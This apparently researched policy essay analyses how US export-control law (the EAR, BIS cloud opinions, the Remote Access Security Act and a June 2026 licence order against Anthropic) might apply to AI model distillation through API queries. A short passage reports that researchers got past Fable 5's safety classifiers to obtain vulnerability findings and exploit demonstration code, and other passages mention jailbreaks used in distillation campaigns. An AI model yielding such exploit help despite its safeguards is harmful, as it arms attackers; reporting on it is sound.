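# Regulating Query Patterns in AI Export Law: Model Distillation and the Exemption for Authorised API Use

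## Background: distillation, API access and the vocabulary of export law

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who abroad may have them. Distillation means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model on the answers of another. It became an export-control issue because a developer in China can distil an American model by sending it questions over the internet. In 2026 members of Congress introduced two bills aimed at that conduct, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in the House and the BLADE Act in the Senate. Both bills depend on how companies sell access to their models, and on legal terms that officials developed for other purposes.

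### What an API query moves

Most businesses that use a leading AI model reach it through an application programming interface (API), a channel between their own software and the computers that run the model. They never hold a copy of the model itself. The customer's program sends a prompt (the text of a question or instruction) and a key that identifies the account. The model owner's computers, or those of a cloud company acting for the owner, run the prompt through the model and send back the resulting text.

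Querying a model through an API does not transfer the model itself. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, said that this file probably takes up several terabytes for today's leading models. She also told the senators that companies guard the weights more closely than anything else they own. A model is closed-source if its owner keeps the weights private and open-weight if its owner publishes them.

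Owners of closed models usually also withhold some of the text. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that companies typically obscure the full chain from users because it makes such good training material. Customers see only the answer, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the model as still a black box to anyone trying to copy it.

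### How answers become training data

Suppose a developer has a small model that is bad at finding faults in code. The developer collects 20,000 short programs, plants a fault in each, and sends them one at a time to a much stronger model with the same request to find, explain and correct the fault. The 20,000 programs, each paired with the strong model's answer, form a training set, and the developer did not have to pay programmers to write the explanations. The developer then trains the small model (the "student") to produce the answers of the strong one (the "teacher").

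Training proceeds by small corrections. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Take a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, … y_T. The training program adds up, over all the tokens in the answer,

−log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}),

where p is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher actually wrote, and it adjusts the student's weights so that the sum shrinks. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.02 adds about 3.9 to the sum. Once the probability has risen to 0.6, the same token adds about 0.5. If the training goes well, the student begins to answer as the teacher would have, including on faulty programs that were never in the file.

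Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In its traditional form, the student model learns from all the probabilities the teacher model assigns to possible answers, for example that a picture is 70% likely to be a cat, 25% a lynx and 5% something else. Customers of a closed model ordinarily see only text, and Sokhansanj found no evidence that the Chinese developers accused of large-scale distillation had obtained anything more. A distiller who works from text alone learns less from each answer and so needs more answers, which is one reason the number of queries matters so much in the legal debate.

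Developers can also use a teacher model without imitating its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes developers who use a stronger model to clean their training data, or to grade their own model's attempts at hard problems so that training can reward the successful ones. A grading query may return a single word, so a rule that covered only the collection of long, detailed answers would miss it.

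How much ability distillation transfers is disputed. It depends on the questions asked, so the developer in the example gets a model that is better at finding faults but gains almost none of the teacher's ability in tax law. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, though it can let a developer speed up or skip parts of the work of building one. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a March memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cautions that a teacher's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned and sometimes bring no improvement. The memo nonetheless favours government action.

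### An ordinary technique, with and without permission

Google distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper and faster Gemini Flash series. OpenAI sells distillation as a service, with tools that let business customers train custom versions of its models. Academics distil commercial models in their research, and Toner reports that the field largely accepts this so long as the researchers are not building a competitor. At the trial of his suit against OpenAI, Elon Musk acknowledged that his competing company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

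Whether distillation is a problem therefore depends on permission and method. Policy papers call distilling a closed model without its owner's permission "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack"; a plainer name is illicit distillation. The papers define it slightly differently. In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, Maldonado defines it by a lack of authorisation, often with deliberate workarounds. IAPS defines it by the intent to extract abilities in breach of the owner's terms of service. CNAS requires unauthorised access at scale and adds that the resulting model must be for a foreign adversary or a party under its control. An American start-up that quietly trained a rival product on OpenAI's answers would meet the first two definitions but not the third.

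Intellectual property law gives model owners little protection against distillation. According to Sokhansanj, copyright does not protect text that has no human author, and an answer that anyone with an account can obtain is hardly a trade secret. Breaching the terms of service is a breach of contract but rarely a computer crime, although using fake identities or stolen credentials can amount to unlawful access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. IAPS thinks that the abilities extracted by a whole campaign might together count as a trade secret, but concedes that this would be a novel reading. Even a strong case can be hard to enforce. Maldonado points out that US prosecutors often cannot enforce charges against people abroad, least of all in China. Export controls and sanctions instead order Americans, and some others who handle American goods, to stop dealing with the foreign party,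 so they do not require bringing that party before a court.

### The vocabulary of export law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, administers controls on goods and technology that have both civil and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR apply to items, which can be commodities, software or technology, meaning technical information such as a chip design. In the basic case, exporting an item means sending it out of the United States, physically or electronically. For some items and destinations, the sender first needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for the transaction. BIS can also require a licence because of the item's intended use or its end user, the party that will ultimately receive it, even if the item could otherwise be exported without one.

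The Entity List is BIS's register of foreign parties to whom nobody may send some or all items subject to the EAR, as the listing specifies, without a licence. The government may add a party if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party is involved in activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This is a fairly low bar, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) notes. BIS often reviews licence applications for listed parties under a presumption of denial, so applicants should expect a refusal. In January 2025 it listed the Chinese AI company Zhipu for advancing China's military modernisation.

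If Zhipu orders advanced chips from an American maker, the chips are the item, their shipment is the export, and Zhipu is the end user. Because Zhipu is on the Entity List, the maker needs a licence, which it will probably not get. If Zhipu instead opens an API account with an American AI company and asks the model a question, the company transfers no weights or software. When CNAS published its paper on 2 June 2026, BIS did not regard answering API queries as the supply of a controlled item, so Zhipu's listing might not have stopped the American company from replying.

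Sanctions can apply without an exported item. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, then freeze the property of named foreign parties and forbid Americans to deal with them, including by providing services. CNAS recommends an order of this kind because it could bar American companies from answering a named developer's queries. The order would still depend on who sends the queries, and someone would first have to establish that the developer had engaged in the conduct being sanctioned.

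### Why governments came to care

The American strategy for staying ahead of China in AI relies heavily on export controls on chips. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, and the controls restrict the sale to China of the chips that do it best. They are meant to preserve the American lead in computing capacity. A Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025, which Just Security cites, put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and the Chinese share at 14%.

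Distillation lets a developer draw on the computing power of the teacher model's owner. The teacher generates its answers on chips in the owner's or a cloud company's data centres, after training runs that the owner has already paid for, which leaves the distiller's own scarce chips free for other work. Even if chip controls work perfectly, the distiller will still get around some of their effect by obtaining the teacher's text. The controls still matter because training the student requires chips, and IAPS notes, citing Anthropic, that distillation at scale takes substantial computing power, so a shortage of chips also limits how much a developer can distil.

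The case for new law is weakest on how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. Officials and companies have shown that large campaigns took place (Anthropic alone counted more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese developers), but not what those developers gained. CNAS explains that outsiders can hardly measure the gain, because they would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require ingredients that only the developer has. It argues instead that competent firms in a highly competitive market would not go to such trouble for nothing. Sokhansanj answers that DeepSeek, which made by far the fewest queries of the three, is among the strongest developers in China, and wants the government to study the effect of distillation before Congress legislates on it. The firms' behaviour does support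 the view that distillation helps, but it does not show whether the help amounts to weeks or years, and the severity of a sensible penalty would depend on that.

Distillation also raises two worries that have little to do with commercial rivalry. A student model can pick up its teacher's abilities without the teacher's safeguards, such as a trained refusal to help with weapons, and abilities that reach a Chinese company may then reach the Chinese military.

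### NSTM-4

The White House turned these concerns into policy on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4) to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's restrictions.

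Kratsios conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted in Asia Times, though they can appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a follow-up to the March memo with the same main title, says that his memorandum also recognises the technique's legitimate role in making open-weight models and in the services that AI companies offer to customers who want their own model. Sokhansanj quotes Kratsios as calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The administration thus committed itself from the start to distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate distillation, but left others to decide where the line falls.

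Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, lists four commitments. The government would tell American AI companies what it knows about the foreign actors running distillation campaigns and their tactics. It would help the companies coordinate, which they had been slow to do because they are unsure what antitrust law lets rivals share. It would work with industry on best practices for detecting and countering the campaigns. Finally, it would "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable".

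The verb in that last promise is weak. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) defends the vagueness, arguing that a government that can choose whether to punish has something to bargain with. IAPS is less satisfied, noting that the memorandum names no enforcement mechanism and omits both the chip controls and the renting of American chips in third countries. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

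The US government has kept to the same distinction since. In July, as the administration accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, Kratsios again praised legitimate distillation and condemned the "large-scale, covert" kind (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned about Chinese distillation (Kelley, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a bill that would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write guidance on the subject.

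Guidance and warnings can leave the boundary between ordinary API use and illicit distillation vague, but a statute with penalties has to define it. A customs officer can identify a chip by its part number, but a stream of API queries has no equivalent marker. The model's owner sells the same answers to ordinary customers, any of whom can rearrange them into training data, as a writer in War on the Rocks observed in August. Illicit distillers differ from those customers in how they got their accounts, how much they query the model, and what they intend to do with the answers. It is unclear whether a law written for goods can be made to cover a pattern of queries.

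## Why export controls follow chips, files and downloads

To determine whether the EAR require a licence, an exporter first considers the item to be sent, then its destination, recipient and intended use. This procedure works very well for chips and reasonably well for computer files. It fails when a foreign customer uses software that stays on its owner's computers, as a closed model does.

### From the item to the licence

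According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover all items in the United States, all items of American origin wherever they are, and some foreign products made with American parts or technology. They exclude published information, the results of fundamental research, and items that another department controls exclusively, such as weapons. An item can fall under the EAR without needing a licence.

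The exporter next classifies the item using the Commerce Control List, which sorts items by technical description and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips belong to ECCN 3A090. Anything that falls under the EAR but is not on the list is classed as EAR99, and most EAR99 goods can be exported without a licence unless BIS restricts the destination, the recipient or the use.

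Suppose an American company has an order for 500 chips of class 3A090 from a buyer in Ireland. The chip controls do not require a licence just because the chips are going to Ireland, but the exporter must also find out who owns the buyer. If the ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen, the sale needs a licence wherever the subsidiary is, as BIS explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Even if the parent is Irish, the exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are meant for nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons activities, as BIS defines them.

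Chips suit this procedure because they can be counted and identified by part numbers and invoices. They remain subject to the EAR after the sale, so the Irish buyer may itself need a licence to sell them on to China. It is also clear who is responsible, because the EAR treat the person in the United States who controls the sending, normally the seller, as the exporter.

Whether the EAR covers a foreign product can also depend on how much of it is American. In most cases a foreign machine falls outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries. Similar percentages apply to foreign technology drawn from controlled American technology. If a teacher model's answers were controlled technology, someone would have to calculate this percentage for the student model, and it is hard to see how, since outsiders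 can hardly measure what a student gains from its teacher.

### Files and downloads

A file has no part number and can be copied perfectly, but each transfer still has a sender, a recipient and a time. The definition in BIS's *Export* begins with any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", so emailing a controlled design to Munich is an export, just as posting it would be. The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is known as a deemed export. Source code is the form of a program that programmers write. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form that a machine runs.

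The drafters adapted these rules to the internet by asking when somebody obtains a usable copy. Sending unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if the file is encrypted from end to end to a set standard and the company does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo, because nobody there can read the encrypted file. Handing over a password requires the same permission as sending the file itself if the person providing it knows that the recipient will use it to open the file without the necessary licence. BIS also classifies a software licence key in the same way as the program it unlocks.

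Some sellers of encryption software must screen downloads. Before releasing a copy to most foreign computers, the seller's system has to check that the address does not belong to a foreign government, give notice that export controls apply, and obtain the customer's acknowledgment that the software is not for government use. A download happens at a particular moment, so the seller has an obvious point at which to make these checks, but a distillation campaign has no such point.

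In January 2025 BIS extended this approach to AI models. Its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme mainly for chips, also added the weights of certain closed models to the control list under a new entry, ECCN 4E091. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it formally rescinded in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rescission also removed the entry for model weights.

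The loss of that entry matters less for distillation than it might seem, because a control on weights guards against the theft or sale of the file, and a distiller never gets the file.

### The cloud opinions

BIS settled its view of remote computing in three advisory opinions, years before distillation became a concern. An advisory opinion is a letter from BIS telling an applicant how the rules apply to the facts the applicant has described.

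The first reply, BIS (2009), concerned companies that rent out computing power over the internet. BIS held that this service was not subject to the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. BIS also warned that sending the customer software or unpublished technical instructions that fell under the EAR would still be an export, and that some services remained forbidden if they helped with weapons.

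In a 2011 opinion, BIS considered whether a cloud provider needed a licence for foreign engineers who maintained its machines and might see a customer's controlled files. It reasoned that the provider needed no licence, because a provider that was not the exporter of those files could not be making a deemed export to its own staff either. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the two opinions together put the burden of compliance on the user of the service, not the provider. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the idea that only the customer could be the exporter to be somewhat at odds with normal export law.

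The third opinion is the closest to the case of an AI model. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with customers who used complete programs on a remote server without downloading them. BIS wrote that the foreign user "sends its data to the cloud for processing" and gets the processed data back, and concluded that "there is no export of software". The applicant had asked about encryption software, which BIS restricts for many foreign governments, and BIS answered that even those governments could use it on an American server without a licence. One lawyer, DeButts (2014), thought the opinion completed the guidance on how to serve foreign customers from the cloud without an export licence. But National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) called the field a minefield, because a provider that sends the customer any software or technology loses the protection.

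When a developer in China sends 20,000 faulty programs to a stronger model on a server in Virginia, only text travels between them. On the reasoning of 2014, no software is exported, and on the reasoning of 2009, the model's owner is merely providing a service. The same reasoning applies to each query. The developer ends up with a training set that the owner would never have agreed to sell, but a test based on whether an item has moved does not take into account what the developer accumulates across queries.

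The opinions do not fit an AI model perfectly. The 2009 applicant described customers who ran programs on their own data and a provider that could not see what they were running. A model's owner runs its own program, can record every prompt and answer, and sends back material that the customer did not supply. BIS ended the 2009 letter by warning that any departure from the stated facts might change the result. The 2014 letter also contains the reservation that "there may be export of technology in this context", which has become more important with AI.

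The Commerce Department has since departed from this approach once, in a June 2026 order to Anthropic that treated foreign access to two of its models as an export. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argued that the order was surprising because officials had applied powers designed for separate transfers of an identifiable item to a model that anyone can call at any time. It did not find export controls on software surprising in themselves, since the government had established in the 1990s that it could control intangible code.

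### When the answer itself is controlled

The 2014 reservation clearly applies when a user in Moscow asks an American model how to build a radar component and receives a correct and detailed answer, because the answer may itself be an item. The EAR define technology as information necessary for purposes such as developing or producing a controlled product, whether an engineer or a machine wrote it. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern weapons and military equipment, take the same approach to what they call technical data.

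The Law Reform Institute worked with an ITAR expert to test whether AI models provide export-controlled information. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the institute's article in Just Security, reports that every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of military equipment. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the results do not show that the information would work.

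It is hard to say who exports such an answer. The 2009 opinion concerned data produced when a customer used rented computers. It found that the customer was the party who benefited from sending the data abroad but could not be the exporter, because an exporter must be in the United States. The provider was not the exporter either, unless it was acting as the customer's agent. On that reasoning, a controlled answer might have no exporter. The article in Just Security argues that the most defensible choice of exporter is the company that runs the model, since it decides who gets access and what safeguards apply. That seems right for a closed model, because the owner's model produces the answer, whereas the customer's program produced the data in the 2009 case.

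The user may also be responsible. Under BIS rules, any act that causes a release of technology "to yourself or another person" needs the same authorisation as an export. A person who gets a model to produce a controlled design arguably performs such an act. This would not relieve the company of liability, because civil penalties for export violations do not depend on fault, and a user's jailbreak is not an automatic defence.

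The exclusion for published information covers an answer that repeats what is already on a public website. Although models learn largely from public text, the exclusion is much less certain to cover an answer that combines scattered facts into new guidance, and a private answer does not become a publication just because anyone may use the model. Compliance also depends on the user's nationality and location, which a model cannot reliably determine. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be unlawful to send to a Russian in Russia.

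This branch of the law regulates exports by their content, so it catches few distillers. One answer about missile guidance may be an illegal export even if the user was only curious, while 20,000 explanations of faulty code are probably not controlled, even if they will train a competitor's model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports Professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual answers could be technology if they are "information necessary" to develop an item that the EAR regulate. A prosecutor might try to extend that idea to training data, but would have to show that the answers were necessary, and the developer in the example could have paid programmers to write the same explanations.

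### Extending control to remote use

Congress and BIS have each tried to close the gap that the cloud opinions left, and both have kept the item at the centre.

The House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, to let BIS regulate remote access to an item as well as its export. Remote access means a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the House committee on competition with China welcomed the bill as a way to stop foreign adversaries from reaching AI chips through the cloud.

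The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. Four senators, two from each party, had introduced their own *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) the previous December.

The House and Senate versions could differ sharply for AI models. Model weights on a server in Virginia are an item in the United States, so the House version can plausibly be read to cover a foreigner who queries the model. The Senate version, as summarised in PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act*, covers only items on the Commerce Control List that foreigners reach through rented cloud infrastructure. It would probably not cover distillation at all, because model weights no longer have an entry on that list and an API customer buys a model's outputs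 rather than renting infrastructure.

Even the House version of the bill would not distinguish distillation from ordinary use. Its definition of remote access covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but these words describe how the access came about, not what the user wants from it. A Chinese hospital that asks a model to summarise medical notes and a Chinese developer that collects training data would both be accessing the same item remotely. BIS could write regulations to separate them, but the bill provides no criterion.

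BIS meanwhile used its existing powers to issue an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know that the centre will supply significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS (2026) said it aimed to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipment.

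If the buyer in Ireland plans to rent its 500 chips to a company in Shenzhen, the exporter may therefore need a licence, even though the buyer and its parent are both Irish. This depends on whether the computing power reaches a threshold of 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 750 of them. If the buyer's 500 chips were H100s, they would fall short unless it had enough others in the same data centre or in one linked to it.

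Unlike older chip controls, the rule also requires a licence if a foreign data centre starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold after receiving its chips, even if the chips never move. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, so whether a licence is needed can depend on what the customer does with the computing.

Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the cloud opinions considerably without overturning them. The rule still depends on the export or transfer of a chip. A data centre in Virginia has received no exported chips, so the rule does not cover the queries it answers.

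The 750-chip threshold is high enough to spare ordinary cloud customers, but it would also exclude most distillation, even if answering queries counted as supplying computing power. If each answer in the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Chinese developers ran to 2,000 tokens, the answers would total 32 billion tokens. A server with eight H100s, writing at a deliberately slow 1,000 tokens a second, would take about a year to produce them. Producing them in a single month would take about twelve servers, which hold roughly a hundred chips, far fewer than 750.

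### Older rules about conduct

Export law has a good deal of experience regulating what people do, as well as what they send. The 2009 opinion pointed to section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts the activities of "U.S. persons", a term that includes American companies, whether or not those activities involve an export.

The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* now forbids Americans to support certain weapons programmes without a licence. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" such a programme. In 2009 the rule covered a service for missile, chemical or biological weapons work only if it would "directly assist" that work. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added support for military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, to the restricted activities.

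Section 744.6 can already apply to an API. If an American company knows that a customer is a Chinese military-intelligence agency, answering even one prompt is a service that may benefit the agency. The company therefore needs a licence, even though no software has moved, and BIS will presumptively refuse it. But if the customer is a Chinese start-up that distils the model to build a shopping assistant, section 744.6 does not apply, however many queries the start-up sends, because distillation is not among the purposes the section lists.

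The ITAR have a similar rule for military work, requiring authorisation to provide a "defense service". The eCFR's *Defense service* defines this partly as "the furnishing of assistance (including training) to foreign persons" in activities such as designing, developing or making military equipment. An engineer who explains a missile fault to a foreign team may be providing a defense service even without handing over any documents. The definition in the University of Washington's *Defense Service* also includes military training of foreign forces, even by correspondence course. Arms-export law has therefore long regulated teaching at a distance through written questions and answers. The definition's breadth has caused trouble, and the State Department's *Revisions to Definition and Controls Related to Defense Services* (2024) proposed to revise it. Most of the definition still depends on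 a list of military equipment, so that part does not cover explaining a fault in ordinary commercial code.

End-use controls are the third precedent, and in one way the closest, because they depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer's purpose. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, so an exporter cannot ignore suspicious circumstances. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All* explains that an exporter who encounters these "red flags" must resolve them before going ahead. BIS can also inform a company that a particular transaction could involve a forbidden use, and the company then needs a licence to proceed.

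A rule on querying could borrow a lot from existing export rules. Export officials already infer hidden purposes from circumstances and decide how sure someone must be before the law expects them to act. In the existing rules, however, the suspicious circumstances usually point to something outside the transaction, such as a weapons programme or a military customer. With distillation, the same queries are both the suspicious circumstance and the harmful act. A red flag also obliges the seller to make inquiries, but does not by itself put the buyer in breach.

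The older rules are also designed for willing suppliers. The chip maker wants the sale and the engineer wants the contract, so the threat of a penalty gives them a reason to refuse. An American AI company already wants to keep illicit distillers out, and usually serves them because they have deceived it about who they are. A licence requirement adds little to the company's motivation and doesn't help it identify distillers, but exposes it to liability when it is deceived. A rule meant to deter distillation has to put its main pressure on the foreign developer or the businesses that supply it with accounts.

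## The June 2026 order that treated model access as an export

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This remains the only case in which the US government has applied export controls to API access itself. Officials were more worried about hacking than distillation, but the order relied on the claim that answering a foreign person's prompt can be an export. An export rule about distillation might have to rely on the same claim.

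### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. The model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous hacking help. Researchers at Amazon found a way round these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

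The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter. Relations were already bad because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

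The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a licence for any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful US resident, or any company incorporated outside the US. The requirement therefore covered a bank in Munich, a Brazilian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later sued over the order on behalf of a customer.

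The document was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for specified transactions. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but Lutnick's letter named no buyer.

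Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic cut off their access too. The company said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it could comply only by suspending both models for everyone. Neither an API key nor an IP address shows whether a user in the United States is American.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For a few days, nobody could use Fable 5, although it was the version with stronger safeguards.

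Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company agreed in return to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Mythos 5 no longer needed an export licence, but it stayed confined to approved American organisations for the time being, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. By September Lutnick was saying that the administration trusted Anthropic and that the company had "done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

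### Is a model "technology"?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries. Both provisions apply only if there is something to control and an act that exports it.

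The government has a reasonable argument that export controls can cover AI models. The controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and Loveless (2026) argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that a leading AI model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. They fit fairly well if the controlled item is the file of model weights, but customers never receive that file. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

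Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, which is harder to justify. Technology has to be necessary for some other item, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) observes that the letter does not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the firm notes that it has done so since at least 1996, long before anyone could have meant a model like Fable.

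Software for conducting cyberattacks is the obvious candidate for the missing item. Under Rozenshtein's theory that a model's individual answers can be technology, a working exploit might qualify, but a summary of a lease would not. That theory supports controlling some answers, but Lutnick had restricted all of them.

Commerce could instead classify the model as software. It would then struggle to restrict access by foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, and a file of weights resembles object code much more than source code.

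In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters do not need one. His answer is consistent with section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but it does not settle the question about section 4817, which has its own procedure.

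### Is a query a "release"?

Even if the models were controlled technology, Anthropic needed a licence only if it exported them. The letter covered sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign persons in the United States. An ordinary query does not obviously do either, and the BIS opinions that treat using software remotely as a service were still on the bureau's website. Mayer Brown adds that Congress would hardly be considering the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had power over remote access. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a bill to settle a doubt.

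BIS's own explanation of "release" is a bigger obstacle. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau said in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it reveals none of the underlying technology. Someone who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the technology that produced it.

Harvard Law Review expects the government to respond by pointing to distillation. If a rival can reproduce much of a model's ability by querying it often enough, giving access starts to look like transferring the technology gradually. The journal compares this to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can often reconstruct source code from object code, though slowly and imperfectly. That possibility does not make handing over object code a release, and it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should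 make access to a model one.

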